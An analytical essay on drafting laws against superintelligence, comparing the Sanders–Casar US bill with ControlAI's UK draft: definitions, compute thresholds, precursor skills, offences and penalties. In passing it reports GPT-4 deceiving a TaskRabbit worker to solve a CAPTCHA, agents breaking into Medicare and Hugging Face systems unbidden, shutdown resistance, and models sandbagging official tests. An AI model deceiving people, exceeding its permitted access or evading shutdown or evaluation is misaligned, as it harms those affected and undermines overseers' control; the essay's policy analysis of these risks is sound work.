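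A narrow bill is also easier politically. From January, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. To override a Trump veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. SAFE and the AI Kill Switch Act each have one Republican sponsor in the House, which is far short of those numbers but more than Sanders and Casar have attracted.

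The short bill would be harder to draft than it sounds, because AI systems already do much of the work in AI laboratories. AP reports that frontier models are writing their developers' internal code. Banning all such use of AI would disrupt every large developer as soon as the law took effect. If the law banned only research with no human involvement, developers could easily avoid it by keeping one person involved.

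ControlAI's draft bans research that AI systems carry out "to a substantial extent" if they determine or materially influence the aims, designs or methods, and if no person has specified or approved those before each important stage. An engineer could therefore ask a model to write and test code for an experiment she had designed. She could also approve plans that the model had written, but the distinction between human-directed and AI-directed research is less clear in that case. She would still be directing the research if she approved three plans a week after reading them properly. She would not be if she approved three hundred a day, although the company could still show an inspector her signature for every one.

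## Defining the system to be banned

Even a short bill against automated AI research must define automated research, and a wider ban must also define superintelligence. No such system exists, so drafters have no example to describe. Their wording must be clear enough for developers to know in advance what to avoid and for a court to decide later whether they complied.

The two main bills use five kinds of test between them.

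| What the law looks at | Wording | Evidence that would satisfy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with people | US sponsors' summary: AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" | Scores for the system and for people on a wide range of tasks |
| Power to defeat the state | UK draft, clause 3: AI able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, and so seriously damage national security | Hacking tests, simulated attacks, expert testimony |
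| Compute | US bill: 10^25 or more operations in training | Training logs, chip records, electricity use |
| Precursor capabilities | US bill: traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. UK draft, clause 5: skills "indicative of proximity to an ASI system" | Tests of each skill |
| Research aim | UK draft, clause 6: "the objective of enabling AI systems acting with material autonomy" to do AI research | Research plans, budgets, messages, records of who chose each experiment |

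Clause 2 of the UK draft defines AI very broadly, as any system that can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers". This covers a spam filter as well as a frontier model, so any limits on which systems are banned have to come from the later clauses.

### Comparison with humans

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition in the three weeks before they introduced their bill. Their summary of 3 September defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces their press release of 23 September, which uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. Press accounts of the bill as introduced also give the narrower definition. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*,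 describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes one that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

The change matters a lot because existing chatbots already do as well as an average adult at many tasks, including translating, summarising, answering exam questions and writing code. Under the old wording, a prosecutor could have argued that they matched people at a broad range of tasks. It is harder to argue that they exceed people in most domains, as the new wording requires.

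A court deciding whether an AI model outperforms humans across cognitive domains would have to choose which humans to compare it with. A model might do better than the average adult in most fields, better than the average professional in some, and better than the best living expert in very few. The court would also have to decide which domains to include and how to weight them. Tax law and organic chemistry presumably count, but it is less clear whether comforting a frightened child is a cognitive domain, or whether chess should carry as much weight as medicine. Expert witnesses for each side could choose lists of domains that favoured their client.

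A legislature could avoid this argument by naming a comparison group, a set of tasks and a pass mark. But developers could then train a model to do badly on the official tasks, or stop just short of the pass mark. An agency could make cheating harder by keeping the tests secret and changing them often, but it would then largely decide what the ban covered.

The summary of 3 September also covered systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. Without such a phrase, a developer could leave out the last stage of training, call the model unfinished and add the missing stage later. The press release of 23 September omits the phrase. The bill needs it or something similar, although the word "easily" would cause disputes. A change that takes a frontier laboratory an afternoon might be impossible for anyone else.

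S. 2938, the testing bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, uses similar wording for one of three conditions, all of which a system must meet. The system must also be able to work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Together, the conditions describe what worries people better than a comparison with humans alone. But a developer could escape the definition by showing that a system lacked any one of the three. This matters less in S. 2938 because the bill does not make superintelligence a crime.

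### Power to defeat the state

Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft defines a system as a superintelligence if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of what it can do to the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This test doesn't compare the system with people. The US bill has a similar test as an alternative to its human comparison, covering AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' early summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example, and their later one mentions only overthrowing it. Removing "undermining" was sensible, because critics could say that a chatbot spreading rumours about an election was undermining the government.

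The British test is much easier to meet than the American one. A system would meet it by getting round the police or the intelligence services if this could seriously harm national security, even without threatening humanity or the survival of the state. Clause 3 also does not require the system to act by itself, although clause 5 requires this of precursor skills. A model that foreign spies used to hide from MI5 might therefore be a superintelligence under the draft, even if the spies made every decision. A law against such a tool might be a good idea, but most people would not call it superintelligent.

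The incidents of 2026 suggest that existing agents fall outside clause 3, though perhaps not by much. If the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website had done the same in Britain, it would have circumvented the government in some sense. But reading health insurance files probably does not seriously damage national security, whereas disabling a police radio network might. A court would want to know the most the model could do, which may be much more than it did in one accidental break-in.

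Officials can't test the model against the real army, so they would have to use war games, experiments on volunteers and replicas of government networks, and then ask experts what the results imply. The answer would partly depend on how many copies of the model they ran, which tools they gave it and how long they let it work.

Under the British definition, a model's legal status would also depend on the state's defences. If a model could break into police systems in March but not in June, because the police had fixed the flaw it used, its status could change without the developer doing anything. Developers would also struggle to test their own compliance, because MI5 will not tell them how well it protects its networks. The definition therefore works only if the government tests models itself and gives developers an answer they can rely on. The draft lets officials test a system during an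 inspection, but it does not let a developer ask for a ruling in advance.

### Compute and how a threshold ages

The US bill's threshold for "advanced AI", 10^25 training operations, is much easier to apply. A developer can estimate the total before training by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and the length of the run. An inspector can check the estimate against chip and electricity records, and neither of them has to predict what the model will be able to do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the same threshold poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to notify regulators, test the model and manage its risks.

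GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was probably the first model above this line. By June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models from about a dozen developers. The total is certainly higher now, but any exact figure would be a guess because most developers no longer publish their training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The line already covers most of the leading commercial models of the last few years, not just a few experimental systems.

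Its larger problem is that it gets out of date as training methods and data improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it has fallen by *g* multiplied by itself *t* times. It has fallen tenfold when *g*^*t* = 10, which gives

*t* = ln 10 / ln *g*.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to produce today, ten times the US threshold. The formula gives the time until somebody could produce the same ability with a training run just below the threshold.

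Estimates of *g* vary a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes *g* a little under 3. Its 95 per cent range for the halving time was roughly five to fourteen months, which corresponds to a *g* of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combined results from many tests, points to a *g* of roughly 6. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tentatively puts the rate at about 60, based on how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an earlier model's abilities falls.

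| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Time for a tenfold fall | Threshold needed after one year to match 10^25 today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.7 × 10^23 |

Legislators need to know how soon someone could build a forbidden system without exceeding the legal limit, and Scher's measure comes closest to showing this. But part of the fall he measured probably comes from distilling larger models. If a pause stopped companies from building larger models, small developers could copy answers only from existing ones, and the fall might slow down.

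If *g* were 3, the new secretary for AI could keep the threshold current by adjusting it once a year, as the US bill requires. At 60, the threshold would be far out of date before each adjustment, and lowering it enough to compensate would extend the law to a very different group of people. At an illustrative $3 an hour for a chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^25 operations costs over $8 million. After one year at the fastest rate, the equivalent run would cost about $140,000, which many start-ups and university departments could afford. The secretary would have to supervise all of them or accept that some could build systems that the threshold used to prevent.

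Training compute is also a poor guide to what specialised models can do. In 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models of DNA, called Evo, to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses do not infect people, but Sanders and Casar cite AI-designed viruses as a reason for their bill. Training the largest Evo 2 model took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the US threshold. A definition based on comparison with humans would miss this model too, because it is good at only one kind of task. The count of training operations also excludes the computing a company uses to run a finished model. A company can often get better results by letting a model work for longer, or by running a thousand copies together.

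The UK draft sets no limit on training operations. Clause 4 treats compute as a resource to monitor, and clause 12 requires regulated suppliers to report customers who receive more than a prescribed share of their capacity. A share does not go out of date in the same way as a number of operations. But as training becomes more efficient, a customer below the reporting level can do more with the same chips. A small share of a very large supplier's capacity could also be a lot of computing power. Ministers would do better to prescribe an absolute amount of computing power as well.

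### Lists of precursor capabilities

If officials can apply the comparison with humans and the test of state power only to a finished system, they may find out too late that it meets the definition. Both bills therefore also list abilities that a developer would probably reach on the way to such a system.

The US bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Two are hacking and the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more, which are the abilities to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sixth is probably resistance to being switched off, because the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial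 Superintelligence* gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of an ability that the bill would forbid.

| Ability | UK draft | US bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | Gaining unauthorised access to computer systems independently | Listed |
| Influence over people | Getting people to do things that cause serious harm | Deceiving humans |
| Weapons | Designing, making or obtaining high-risk technology independently | "Uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |
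| Money | Obtaining or directing enough to buy infrastructure, services or staff | Apparently not listed |
| AI research | A separate ban, in clauses 6 and 14 | Automating or greatly accelerating it |
| Self-modification | Not listed | Listed |
| Resisting shutdown | Not listed | Probably listed |

According to Reason, the US bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits. The British draft does not forbid a system merely for having a precursor skill, but it requires developers to take precautions against "material" improvements. Clause 13 defines an improvement as material if an expert in testing AI would consider it a meaningful increase. Existing models could stay on the market, and the restrictions would apply mainly to their successors.

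ControlAI's definitions of its four skills all require that the system be able to act "independently", meaning that people only give nominal approval, follow the system's directions or play some other minor part. This limit is useful because it excludes a model that helps a human hacker write code under her direction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would meet the requirement, since nobody had directed the attack.

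Some of the definitions are still too wide. An adaptive trading program already directs financial assets without a person approving each trade, and its profits could pay for services or staff. A program that designs drones or delivery robots could come under the weapons heading, which includes vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm". This part of the draft binds the Crown, so it could restrict the Ministry of Defence's research. Clause 5 requires that greater skill be a reasonable sign of approaching superintelligence, and a court might use that to exclude ordinary trading software. But the draft also requires ministers to specify all four skills, so the court might think Parliament had already decided that they meet this test.

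The manipulation skill would be hard to test. It covers getting people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious physical, material or psychological harm, and the draft mentions psychosis and sustained social isolation. ControlAI presumably had chatbot users in mind. Researchers cannot ethically test whether a model can persuade volunteers to hurt themselves. They could test the model on simulated people or study complaints from real users, but neither would prove much about what a new model could do.

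None of the UK's precursor rules would apply until ministers made regulations. The draft would come into force three months after royal assent, but it sets no deadline for listing compute, the four skills or automated research. A Home Secretary who disliked the Act could delay the regulations until somebody took her to court. Parliament could prevent this delay by putting the four skills and automated research in the Act and letting ministers add to them later. The draft already requires both Houses to approve any additional skills or research aims.

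The US traits are shorter, which makes them harder to apply. AI systems can already deceive humans, for example. In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Many coding agents can edit the files that hold their own instructions, which might count as modifying their functions. Almost any source of scientific information gives some uplift to a weapon designer, so to apply that trait fairly, a court would need to know how much uplift counts and whether it is uplift to a novice or to a trained virologist.

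### Banning a research aim

Clause 6 of the UK draft defines automated AI research, unlike the other precursors, as an "objective", meaning something researchers are trying to achieve. It lists six kinds of work that AI systems might do: choosing research questions, designing and training models, creating training data, building the feedback that models learn from, running a whole research project, and designing and making AI chips and other hardware.

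Evidence of an objective is often easier to find than evidence of a capability. Prosecutors could use research plans, budget requests, job advertisements and messages between staff, and would not have to prove that the project had worked or ever could. They could therefore act while the researchers were still far from success, although this could also encourage researchers to write less down.

The draft is inconsistent about whether it bans an aim or an activity. Clause 14 makes it a crime to engage in "activities falling within the description" of the objective, but an objective is not an activity. A company might do the listed work just to make its data centre cheaper to run, without wanting to automate its researchers' jobs. In clause 6, the subsection defining autonomy also refers to itself by mistake. Parliamentary lawyers could easily correct both mistakes, which matter because they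 could affect whether someone receives a life sentence.

The wording of a ban might cover work that AI companies already do. In May 2025 Google DeepMind, which is based in London, announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose computer code, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and had cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve itself ran on Gemini models, so it had helped to improve the training of the kind of model it used.

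AlphaEvolve might still be legal under the draft, because people set its goals and decided how to score its answers. Prosecutors would reply that it chose the designs and tested one after another without anyone approving each one. The outcome would depend on what counts as a "material stage" of research. If each test counts, the draft bans a useful tool that does not reduce people's control over the research as a whole. If only the start of a project counts, an AI system could do months of work after one approval. The regulations could give examples of what does and does not count, and developers would probably learn more from those than from the definition.

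### Whether the US bill would outlaw existing models

In November, Reason argued that the US bill would criminalise AI that developers already have. It cited the sponsors' September press release, which states that models can hack into computers by getting round restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors, so the models would be illegal if the sponsors are right about what they can do.

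Reason also cites a 5 November assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If more than half of the extra speed came from AI, progress without it would have been at most one and a half times the old rate, which means that Anthropic's use of AI made progress at least a third faster.

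It is debatable whether a speedup of a third, or even a doubling, counts as "greatly" accelerating research. METR's estimate also concerns tasks with clear goals, and much of a researcher's job is deciding which goals are worth pursuing. But Reason points out that the bill covers automating research as well as greatly accelerating it, and the bill does not qualify "automate" with an adverb such as "greatly".

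Companies' own figures suggest that the automation of AI research is partial but growing fast. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) takes these figures from a study co-written by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In August, Anthropic said that its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only general direction from people, up from 1 per cent in March. This figure needs some caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led. OpenAI said in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

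A court could read automating "the process" of AI research as automating all of it, which no company's published figures show that its models can yet do. If automating part of it is enough, the bill bans every good coding assistant. A defendant would argue for the narrower reading, and US judges tend to favour defendants when a criminal law is truly ambiguous. But a company deciding whether to keep selling a model could not be sure of that result.

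The sponsors reply that they want to act before superintelligence exists. Casar said in the September release that the bill "would immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including AI's capacity to take over from humans in developing new AI. He said on a press call that month that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Clause 1 of the UK draft similarly makes monitoring and restricting precursors a purpose of the law. If AI systems could design their own successors, a law that applied only to superintelligence might leave officials a few weeks to respond, or no time at all.

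This is a good reason to have a list of precursors. Reason's complaint that the bill punishes AI for what it could do, and not for harm it has done, is weak because governments also ban possession of nerve agents that have not hurt anyone. Reason has a stronger case against the way the list works, because the ban on possession would apply to models that companies already sell and people have already downloaded. This conflicts with the pause elsewhere in the bill, which would apparently leave released models on the market, and is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance, reported by Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

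The sponsors could fix most of this. They could adopt the British approach and restrict further improvements. They could also exempt models released before a certain date, but that date should fall before they announce the exemption, or developers will rush to release whatever they have. Under their summary, a department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so the bill could give companies time to remove a trait before possession became illegal. However, developers do not know how to remove some abilities reliably. For example, a model's skill at finding security flaws in order to fix them can also be used to break in.

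The definition also begins with any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. If a court treated the six traits as examples, prosecutors could add long-term planning, better memory or greater intelligence. The sponsors should state that the list is complete and let the new department propose additions by public rule. Otherwise, companies could also challenge the law as too vague.

### The cloning law of 2001

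Britain has already had to fix a technology ban because its definition seemed to miss a new cloning technique. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 controlled the creation and use of human embryos outside the body, and defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Parliament had considered cloning, and the Act banned replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, the method people then expected cloners to use.

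In 1996, scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep by another method. They replaced the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with the nucleus of a cell from an adult sheep, so fertilisation never took place. The government maintained that the 1990 Act would still cover a human embryo made this way. The ProLife Alliance, which opposed embryo research, asked the High Court to decide. On 15 November 2001, Mr Justice Crane ruled that the Act did not cover such an embryo, which meant that, for the time being, no statute stopped anyone from trying to clone a person in Britain.

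Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act within three weeks, and it became law on 4 December. Its main provision made it a crime to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". The maximum sentence was ten years in prison. The Act did not define cloning or mention cell nuclei, so a cloner could not avoid the ban by inventing a new technique.

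The government then won on appeal. In January 2002 the Court of Appeal decided that the 1990 Act had covered the method used to make Dolly after all, and the House of Lords agreed in March 2003. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, reasoned that Parliament had wanted to regulate all live human embryos made outside the body and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to make one. This gives drafters only limited reassurance, because the legal position was uncertain for sixteen months and judges may be less willing to read a definition broadly when doing so could send someone to prison for life.

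The 2001 Act could be so short because it banned only one physical act: placing in a woman an embryo not created by fertilisation. A doctor knows whether she is implanting an embryo and whether it came from fertilisation. Hardly anyone had a legitimate reason to implant any other kind, so Parliament needed no exemptions. The Act could leave embryo research to the regulator that already licensed it, because an embryo cannot become a baby until somebody implants it.

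AI development has no equivalent of implantation. A model's abilities grow over weeks of training, and the last day of a run that produces a superintelligence might look the same as the last day of any other run. Releasing a model is a distinct act, but a law against release would come too late if an agent escaped during testing. The forbidden research also resembles ordinary research that thousands of people do for good reasons.

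A law might ban letting an AI system change a model's weights without a person's approval. However, in all training, a program changes weights millions of times without anyone approving the changes. The law would therefore have to distinguish an ordinary training program from an AI system that had taken over a researcher's decisions. Clause 6 of the UK draft needs a long passage to make this distinction.

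A compute limit is the closest AI equivalent to the 2001 Act. Parliament could make it a crime to train any model with more than a stated number of operations. The offence would fit in one sentence, and developers would know in advance whether they would be committing it. If the estimates of falling compute needs are right, within seven months to two years developers could legally produce an ability that now takes ten times the limit. Parliament would have about that long to write a fuller law. The cloning Act was also a stopgap, which Parliament replaced with more detailed rules in 2008, but human reproduction changed much less in those seven years than AI changes in a single year.

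## Writing the offence and setting the penalties

The cloning Act defined its crime in one sentence, but ControlAI's draft bill creates several crimes, some of which could apply to people who have no interest in building a superintelligence. To convict someone, prosecutors would usually have to prove that the defendant did a forbidden act with a particular state of mind (the "mental element"), such as intention or recklessness. The defendant could then rely on any defence the law allows.

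### What the bills forbid

These are the main offences and penalties in ControlAI's draft of May 2026:

| Clause | Forbidden conduct | Mental element | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7(1)(a) | Work designed to develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development | Intention | Life in prison, or a turnover-based fine for a company |
| 7(1)(b) | Work that risks developing one or facilitating its development | Recklessness | The same |
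| 9 | Deploying or operating a superintelligence | Intention | The same |
| 14 | Automated AI research | Intention | The same |
| 13 | Failing to take the precautions ministers prescribe | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | A fine that ministers set by regulation |
| 19 | Falsifying, destroying or hiding information | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison |
| 12 | Failing to keep or supply records of computing capacity | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | A civil penalty |

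Much of clause 7's breadth comes from the word "facilitate", which under the draft includes automated AI research and any work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill such as hacking. Someone who does either on purpose appears to commit the main offence, which can carry a life sentence, even if she has never thought about superintelligence. A developer who improves the same skill by accident, after neglecting a precaution, might face only a fine under clause 13.

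Clause 9 is narrower because it has no recklessness offence. English courts usually assume that a defendant must know the facts that make her act a crime, so a company that released a system without checking what it could do might not be guilty under clause 9. The system's developer might still be guilty of reckless development. But a British company that downloaded a system from abroad and ran it carelessly might not be guilty under either clause, because it didn't develop the system.

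The draft also has no offence of possession. The US bill would forbid people to build, possess or fund a banned system, and *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, reports that it would also forbid acquiring or distributing one. If a thief copied the weights of a superintelligence onto a drive in Leeds and left them there, the American approach would cover this more clearly than the British one.

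Some cross-references in the May draft point to the wrong place. Clause 20 provides the fine for ignoring a precaution, but refers to clause 13(7), which requires ministers to review their own risk assessment. The offence is in clause 13(9), so on a literal reading it has no penalty. Clause 18 refers to a clause 14(1) that does not exist, and clause 6(5) refers to itself instead of clause 6(4). The clauses on inspections and emergency planning contain similar errors. Judges can correct an obvious drafting error, but they are reluctant to do so when the correction would expose someone to punishment. These errors may already be fixed in Sobel's version, and if not, Parliament could easily fix them.

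### Intention and recklessness

Under clause 7(3), a defendant accused of acting intentionally cannot argue in her defence that she hoped to produce benefits, that she was following a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a sideline to other research. The drafters presumably expected every AI company to make these arguments. The exclusions do not apply to a charge of recklessness, so a defendant could still argue that the likely benefits made a small risk reasonable.

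Clause 8 sets two conditions for recklessness. The work must have carried a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence or facilitating its development. The defendant must also have ignored that risk, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

Clause 8 is harsher than the usual English rule on recklessness because it would also convict a developer who never considered the risk. Since *R v G* (2003), a defendant has generally been reckless only if she knew about the risk. In that case, the House of Lords quashed the arson convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set light to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. English law does allow a life sentence for carelessness in gross negligence manslaughter, but somebody must have died and the carelessness must have been exceptionally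 bad.

Clause 8 would help the prosecution in two ways. Clause 8(2) presumes a substantial risk if the work materially improved a precursor skill. Clause 8(3) treats a developer's breach of a prescribed precaution as enough to prove recklessness if the breach was connected to the risk, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Clause 8(2) has no such exception. A court might still let the defendant rebut the presumption, partly for human rights reasons, but Parliament should state whether this is allowed.

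The draft defines "material" only for clause 13, as a meaningful increase in the system's own ability. A judge would probably use the same definition for clauses 7 and 8. If so, a student who improved an old model from terrible at hacking to mediocre could trigger the presumption, even if thousands of people already had access to a model that was much better at it. The presumption makes more sense for a model that is already among the most capable in the world.

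Clause 8 might also discourage testing. The court must consider whether the defendant ignored warnings or test results, and it compares the defendant with a reasonable person who had the same knowledge. A company that ran few tests would have fewer results that could count against it. Prosecutors could argue that the company failed to give the risk proper thought, but that would be easier to prove if the regulations under clause 13 required specific tests on specific dates.

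### Employees, directors and companies

Clause 22 makes an individual guilty of someone else's offence if she is partly responsible for it or takes part in work that contributes to it. An engineer could therefore receive a life sentence for her employer's crime. To defend herself, she would have to show that she did not intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, could not reasonably have known she was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

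She needs to show all three. An electrician at a data centre could probably do that, but an engineer who understood the project would fail on the second point, however careful she had been. If she told her manager the work was illegal but carried on after he overruled her, she would have no defence. This gives her a strong reason to resign or to use the whistleblowing scheme that the draft also requires. When sentencing her, the court would have to consider her role, her seniority, any steps she took to reduce the risk and whether she cooperated with investigators.

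Companies can commit the offences too, but it is harder to prove what a company intended. Prosecutors have traditionally had to show that someone senior enough to be the company's "directing mind" had the intention. Parliament has been widening this rule to cover a larger group of senior managers, starting with economic crimes in 2023. Recklessness under clause 8 may be easier to prove against a company, because the court can ask what a reasonable company with the same staff and money would have done.

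The US bill is more lenient towards junior staff. According to Tom's Guide, its prison sentences apply to certain company decision-makers and to people unaffiliated with a company if they recklessly violate the law. In US criminal law, recklessness normally means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so a defendant who never thought about the risk would have a stronger defence than in Britain. But a junior engineer at a large laboratory might face no prison sentence for work on a forbidden model, while a hobbyist who kept the same model on a home computer could face 20 years.

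### A security firm improves a model

Suppose a small British firm checks its customers' software for flaws. It fine-tunes a freely available model on thousands of old flaws and their fixes. In the firm's tests, the model finds 30 of 100 flaws planted in test programs before the training and 60 afterwards. It also breaks into a replica of an office network without help in 2 of 20 attempts before the training and 9 of 20 afterwards.

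The improvement would have special legal effect only if ministers had already listed hacking as a precursor skill, and we assume they have. The draft defines this skill as the ability to gain unauthorised access "independently", and the replica test is good evidence of that ability. An expert would almost certainly call the improvement meaningful.

The next question is whether the firm designed its training to produce this result. Customers often want proof that an attacker could exploit a flaw, because most programs have more flaws than anyone has time to repair. If the firm trained the model to break in so that it could supply this proof, it intentionally did work designed to improve a precursor skill, which on a literal reading is the gravest offence in the draft. Protecting its customers would be no defence, because clause 7(3) excludes beneficial purposes.

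If the firm trained the model only to find flaws and the break-in ability was a side effect, prosecutors would have to rely on recklessness. Clause 8(2) would presume a substantial risk, and the court would decide whether a reasonable security firm would have gone ahead. A firm would have a good case if it followed the prescribed precautions, tested the model early and stopped to take advice after the second network test, but not if it saw the result and ordered more of the same training. In that case, prosecutors might argue that the firm had begun to improve the break-in ability on purpose.

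The engineers would be in a similar position. They knew what the training was for and saw the results, so they could hardly claim that they could not have known. Their best defence would be that the firm had committed no offence for them to share in.

The precautions could make the business unworkable. The regulations must require developers to filter out training data that might improve a precursor skill, and to look for related abilities that could transfer to it. A collection of software flaws is the kind of data that improves hacking. Keeping a person in charge of every attack would not help much, because the draft's test is whether the system can act independently, not whether the firm lets it.

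Nobody would expect the Crown Prosecution Service to seek life sentences for people at a firm like this. But the draft does not require the Attorney General's consent for a prosecution, so in England and Wales a private person or campaign group could start one. The Director of Public Prosecutions could take over the case and stop it, but by then the firm might have lost its investors and insurance. The National Cyber Security Centre would also risk prosecution if it trained a defensive model, because the draft binds the Crown.

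An American case shows how a court might rescue a defendant. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, put irritant chemicals on the car and letterbox of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Congress had not clearly intended the law to cover an ordinary local assault. The security firm could make a similar argument in Britain, but Bond waited years for that ruling.

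Parliament could protect the firm more reliably by changing clause 7 so that the main offence applies only above a published level of ability. The firm could then work freely on models below that level, and would need AISI's approval for defensive projects that exceed it. A general exemption for defensive work would be too broad, because a leading AI company could train a model that is extremely good at hacking and call it a defensive tool.

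### Working out the fines

For the most serious offences, a company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous business year, whichever is greater. The 10 per cent limit applies to companies with a turnover above £180 million. If the offence continues, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover.

| Turnover in the previous year | Maximum fixed fine | Maximum daily fine | Total if the offence continues for a year |
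| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | £18 million | Nothing | £18 million |
| £180 million | £18 million | About £25,000 | £27 million |
| £30 billion | £3 billion | About £4.1 million | £4.5 billion |

These limits are better suited to large established companies than to well-funded start-ups. Safe Superintelligence, an American company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. If a company like that broke the law in Britain, its maximum fine would be £18 million, and daily fines would add nothing to that even if it continued for a year.

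The fine, roughly $24 million, may be less than the cost of the illegal training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. That estimate spreads the price of the hardware over its useful life and leaves out research staff and earlier experiments, so developing the model cost considerably more. The paper also found that the cost of the most expensive runs was multiplying by about 2.4 each year. An investor could treat the fine as a modest extra expense, although the risk of prison would still worry the directors.

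Using the previous year's turnover also helps companies that grow quickly. If turnover rises from £10 billion to £30 billion, the maximum fine for an offence in the second year is £1 billion, not £3 billion. A large company might also lower its maximum fine by putting the work in a subsidiary with no revenue, because the draft refers to the turnover of the "person" who commits the offence. Prosecutors could charge the parent with facilitating the work, but they would need evidence of its involvement. The Online Safety Act 2023 uses the same figures of £18 million and 10 per cent, but it lets the regulator count the whole group's revenue when it holds a parent company jointly liable.

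The simplest fix is to delete the draft's maximum fine. Crown Court fines are normally unlimited, so the maximum stops a judge from imposing a larger fine on a rich start-up. Parliament could also set a minimum daily fine. S. 2938, the testing bill in the U.S. Congress, has one that applies even to developers with no revenue.

By contrast, the draft may give ministers too much freedom over the smaller fines. Ministers would set both the amount and the percentage for breaching precautions. The Act would set no upper limit, so a minister could make this fine larger than the one for building a superintelligence. Their regulations setting the fine would take effect unless Parliament voted to reject them.

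### Forfeiture and destruction

A court that convicts someone of one of the gravest offences must order them to forfeit the models, data, code, research records and computers relevant to the offence. The court must then have these destroyed, except for specified items needed for evidence or an investigation. The order also covers copies, backups and anything derived from the forfeited material.

The case for destroying the weights is strong, because a company that had paid its fine could otherwise keep using the model that led to its conviction, or sell it abroad. Destroying the computers is harder to justify. The same chips could run weather forecasts or search for new drugs, and the government could sell them or give them to a university. If a training run used 10,000 chips worth £25,000 each, the court would have to scrap £250 million of equipment. Much of it might belong to a cloud company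 that knew nothing about the crime, and the draft does not give that company a right to object. By contrast, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 requires a court to let an owner argue against forfeiture before ordering it.

The definition of what the court can take is also too narrow, because it covers only items used in developing, testing or running "an ASI system". The security firm could be guilty of facilitating superintelligence even though its own model was nowhere near superintelligent, and its lawyers would argue that the court had no power to take the model. A company guilty of automated AI research could argue the same. ControlAI probably intended both models to be destroyed, so the definition should cover anything used in or produced by the offence.

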